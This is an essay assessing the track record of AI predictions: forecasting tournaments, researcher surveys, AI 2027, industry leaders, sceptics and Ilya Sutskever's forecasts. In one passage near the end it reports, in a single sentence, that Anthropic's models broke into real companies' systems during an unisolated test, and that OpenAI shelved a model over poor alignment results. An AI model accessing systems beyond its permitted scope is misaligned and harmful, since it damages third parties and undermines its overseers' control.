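Things people find easy, such as recognising a cup or crossing a room, turned out to be harder for machines than things people find hard. These men had seen programs prove theorems in logic and play passable draughts, and they seem to have assumed that what people find easy would be easier for machines too. The same inference is tempting in 2026, when models prove famous theorems and still fail most freelance projects.

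Critics of AI made mistakes too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's criticism and the organisers' hopes for the 1956 Dartmouth AI conference, and found that experts were generally overconfident.

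People in the field joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this by measuring how many years ahead 95 predictions had placed its arrival. The most common gap was 15 to 25 years, among experts and non-experts alike. The experts disagreed considerably with one another, and their predictions looked much like earlier ones that had failed.

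A date 15 to 25 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to interest funders and far enough off that the forecaster will have retired or changed jobs by then. But the clustering of predictions in that range doesn't prove that they are all worthless. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "15 to 25 years" between 2005 and 2015 will have been right. That group includes Shane Legg, who in 2011 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and still expects it, as he defines it, by then.

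One of the study's best-known results, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore provides no evidence that other people know as much as experts about when AI will arrive. The clustering is a separate result, though it comes from predictions that somebody thought worth recording, not from a representative sample.

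Sutskever's range overlaps with the suspicious range only in its last five years, 15 to 20 years out. His range starts in late 2030, which is soon enough to check, but if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, that would count against his forecast only if he had given such an early arrival much probability.

### Two forecasting tournaments

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists predict and argue about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasion. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's results on tests: the Olympiad, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the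 probability each group gave to the result AI achieved, and the Brier score when each result is treated as a yes-or-no question.

| Test | Superforecasters | Score | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |

Both groups did worse than a coin toss on every row. Better language models drove all four results, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

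The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 3% of what superforecasters expected. The forecasters overestimated how fast companies would build industrial plants, so general pessimism about technology does not explain why they underestimated software.

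Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. This gives some support to people who extrapolate METR's time horizons and ignore arguments about whether current methods must stall. The support is limited because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, and extending a trend can't predict a change of direction.

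The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. A three-year track record may therefore be little help in deciding whose date for superintelligence to trust. One of the next questions to be resolved is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst.

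An earlier tournament had a more complicated result. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast was a spread of probabilities over possible values, and Prieto recorded where in that spread the true value fell. If the forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of the true values should fall in the top tenth of the spread, a tenth in the next, and so on.

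Prieto found no bias across all the questions combined, but forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also seemed slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as the share prices of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

Some of those questions had little to do with AI. Some of the computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of new papers over six months, which depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The forecasts were described as "unbiased", but they were only slightly more accurate than assuming every value in the permitted range was equally likely.

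### Milestones in surveys of researchers

In 2016, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts in 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. AI had started to write high-school essays a few years earlier than the researchers expected, but it could not yet fold laundry or play the video game Angry Birds as well as they had expected by then.

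That verdict came too early to include the largest errors. The same researchers had expected AI to prove theorems publishable in leading mathematics journals in the late 2050s. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

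Checking forecasts early nearly always makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were. If researchers predict one milestone for 2020 and another for 2059, and neither has happened by 2023, only the first prediction can count as a mistake. The second milestone may still arrive thirty years ahead of schedule, but nobody can know that yet.

Todd's own forecasts show that even a bullish forecaster can underestimate AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86.

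He attributes part of the error to how test scores rise. Suppose a model's odds of success on a typical problem double every two months. Its score rises from 2% to about 7.5% in four months, and later from 25% to about 57% in another four. Someone who extends the first rise in a straight line will badly underestimate the second, even though the odds double at the same rate throughout.

People who follow AI closely have sometimes overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that the group AI Digest ran to test the outlook of *AI 2027*. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies earned.

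### How the fast forecasts did

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, a scenario they wrote with others, by comparing how fast each measure had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. One of the worst misses was SWE-bench Verified, where the predicted rise was from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025 and the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

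The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Giving each prediction equal weight produces 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, so the authors weighted the categories equally instead. They later raised their estimate to about 75% in July and slightly more in August.

Those grades are already out of date. The AI Futures Project listed some of the predictions that the scenario and its forecasting model implied for the end of 2026, and most of them can now be checked.

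| Measure | Implied for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic, September) |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | 1.9 times | About 2.4 times |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | About three working weeks | Roughly 4 to 9 hours |

The revenue figure comes from Todd. The 2.4 is inferred from two sources. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and if software and computing power contribute equally to progress, as in Cotra's split, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast. The task length is METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability, converted to 80% with the formulas Ord has used. At the current doubling time, it would reach three working weeks in 14 to 18 months, although the companies' unreleased models may be closer.

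*AI 2027* was therefore too slow in its forecasts for money and research, and too fast in its forecast for how long an agent can work by itself. It predicted that long unaided work and faster research would arrive at about the same time, but faster research has come without long unaided work, as Patel's argument also requires.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He expected models to outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, which they do on well-specified tasks but not on whole projects. He correctly predicted that companies would invest on an enormous scale, but he also expected openly available models to stop being competitive, and the best Chinese ones are only months behind the leaders. The leading companies' secrets therefore protect their lead for less time than he assumed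 in his national security proposals.

His most important claim was that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Halfway through 2026 there was little sign of this, and the claim looked doubtful. METR's assessment of Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical results have since made it look much more plausible, with a year left. He also extrapolated that a single company would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026. That seemed far off in the spring, but by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that figure, although neither had done so alone.

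In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, which is clearly right for the software industry as a whole. At the leading AI companies, AI now writes most of the code, so the forecast looks late rather than wrong there. But the share of code AI writes is a better measure of how much typing it does than of how independently it works. At Google, people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes.

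Amodei's timing fits Todd's proposed rule of thumb that what company leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen. It is too early to apply the rule to the biggest claim. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system as able as Nobel Prize winners across most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance under a stricter definition. As of December 2026, models meet such a standard in mathematics but still fall short in many other fields, so Anthropic will probably miss its date. It is much harder to say whether it will miss by one year or ten.

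### How the sceptics did

Gary Marcus's clearest mistake about AI progress concerned mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming advances in the subject. Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true in about a year.

Marcus's forecasts of how useful AI would be have been more accurate. At the start of 2025 he predicted that companies would hype AI agents all year but that agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. The evidence from that year supports him, including the 2.5% success rate on freelance projects. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that at the end of 2027 there will be at least three tasks on a list of ten that AI still can't do. One is to turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check, which models can now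 do in many cases. Another is to write Pulitzer-quality books. The bet is weak evidence of what Marcus expects, because Brundage offered odds of ten to one, which made it worth taking even if Marcus thought he had only about a 9% chance of winning.

Yann LeCun said in January 2022 that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. At the end of 2026, with three years left, every leading system still has a language model at its centre, and the prediction would come true only if the field changed its methods quickly and almost completely.

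The economist Bryan Caplan is one of the few sceptics who bet on an exact test. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his university exams, he bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got its first A about two months later.

In August 2025, the professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting contest. He thinks his claim was probably right when he made it, but he no longer suspects that language models are the wrong tool for forecasting.

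Most of the sceptics' failed predictions named a test task or question that a model would be unable to handle, and developers are good at fixing such failures. Marcus's warning about agents concerned how often they go wrong in ordinary use, and it held for the year he gave. It may not hold for later years, since the best agents' success rate on freelance projects had risen more than sixfold by July 2026.

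### Sutskever's own record

Sutskever took the idea of near-term AGI seriously long before most of his colleagues, saying in a 2018 talk that it was a serious possibility. In May 2023 he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote for OpenAI that within ten years AI might conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That July he and Jan Leike announced a new OpenAI team, saying that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". The team had four years to solve the main problems of controlling such a system, but OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when both men left.

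None of these statements has been proved wrong, but they would be hard to prove wrong, because "conceivably" and "could" are compatible with a 5% chance. Still, saying superintelligence could arrive by 2030 gives a different impression from saying, in late 2025, that it is 5 to 20 years away, since that range starts only as the decade ends. Sutskever seems to have moved his dates later as most public forecasters began to move theirs earlier. He may have learned something at SSI or OpenAI that justified this, or he may have changed what he was forecasting, from an AI that outperforms experts to one that learns as well as a person.

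His interview with Patel contains several predictions that should be testable before superintelligence arrives. The most important is the stall, which can't be scored because he gave no date for it, though the main trends showed no clear sign of it after one year. He expected companies to resemble one another and earn very large revenues during a stall. Both have happened, but we would also expect both if several companies were advancing quickly at about the same speed.

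Sutskever was more specific about how people would behave as AI became visibly more powerful. He expected fierce competitors to cooperate on safety, and mentioned a small first step by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had tested each other's models that summer. By the end of 2026 the two companies had gone further, though they had only exchanged proposals and not yet reached an agreement. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with them but objected to their measure. Cooperation also carries a legal risk that Sutskever didn't mention. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down was an illegal pact between competitors.

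Sutskever also said that companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI's mistakes no longer made it seem weak. They have become more paranoid, but "much more" is at best half right. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model, because of poor results in alignment tests. Abandoning a product costs money, so this is better evidence of caution than a public statement of concern. But OpenAI released a more capable successor in November, and over the summer Anthropic's models had broken into real companies' systems because nobody had checked that a test was cut off from the internet.

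Sutskever's prediction that governments and the public would want to do something has come true in the United States, though it was easy to meet because it required only a desire to act. Six companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House in September, and Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The European Union, however, postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until at least the end of 2027.

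He deserves credit for these social predictions, but they don't support his technical argument. Anyone who expected AI to become much more powerful could have made them, including people who think current methods will lead to superintelligence. He tied all three to AI that was visibly growing in power, and they began to come true within a year. This suggests that AI gained power faster than someone expecting a stall might have thought.

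### What forecasters tend to get wrong

Most groups of forecasters, including superforecasters, researchers and Metaculus, have underestimated how quickly AI would master well-defined tests. They were furthest off in mathematics. SWE-bench Verified was an exception in 2025, when forecasters overestimated progress because they expected the very fast gains they had just seen to continue.

Part of this may come from how people choose what to forecast. Forecasting questions need clear answers, so the people who write them pick well-known benchmarks, and companies work hard to raise their scores on those. If Sutskever is right that companies design training tasks with the tests in mind, the forecasters' errors come partly from that effort. Forecasters were not wrong to think that general improvement in AI would take longer.

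AI optimists have usually expected AI to work on its own sooner than it did. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Sam Altman suggested that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Neither prediction came true on time. *AI 2027* was also too early, though by less, in its forecast of the length of tasks AI could complete.

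Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that the companies passed that by July. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total employment or output by now. Those who expected more were mainly company leaders. The two results are compatible because customers can buy a great deal of AI before it replaces many workers.

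These errors suggest different conclusions about when a human-like learner will arrive. Such a system would have to work alone for months in an unfamiliar job, and enthusiasts have expected that kind of ability too soon. But if researchers can turn "learns as well as a person" into a test with a score, experience suggests that models will reach a high score sooner than most people expect, and that critics will then argue about whether the test measured learning.

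### Which forecasts people remember

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post's accuracy but lists some errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. Most of the 2021 post does hold up well, though Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had a reason to stress its successes because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

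Thousands of people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone reread the ones who were wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each make five predictions by tossing a coin. About 31 of them will get all five right, and anyone who hears only about those 31 will think they are gifted. Kokotajlo's predictions were far more detailed than coin tosses, so luck alone probably doesn't explain their success. But someone who picks a forecaster because of one famous success should expect the next forecast to be less accurate. The same selection effect applies to Legg's 2011 date, because few people would quote it now if AI had stopped improving in 2015.

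AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Loud predictions are usually extreme and have short deadlines, so this is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. The loudest sceptical claims would probably do as badly.

One protection is to publish a fixed set of predictions every year and grade all of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this for 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. However, its editors grade their own forecasts and give no probabilities, so it is hard to judge a hit rate of 48% without knowing how bold the predictions were. If Sutskever had said in November 2025 that he was, for instance, 70% confident of a visible stall by the end of 2027, his forecast could be scored in a little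 over a year.
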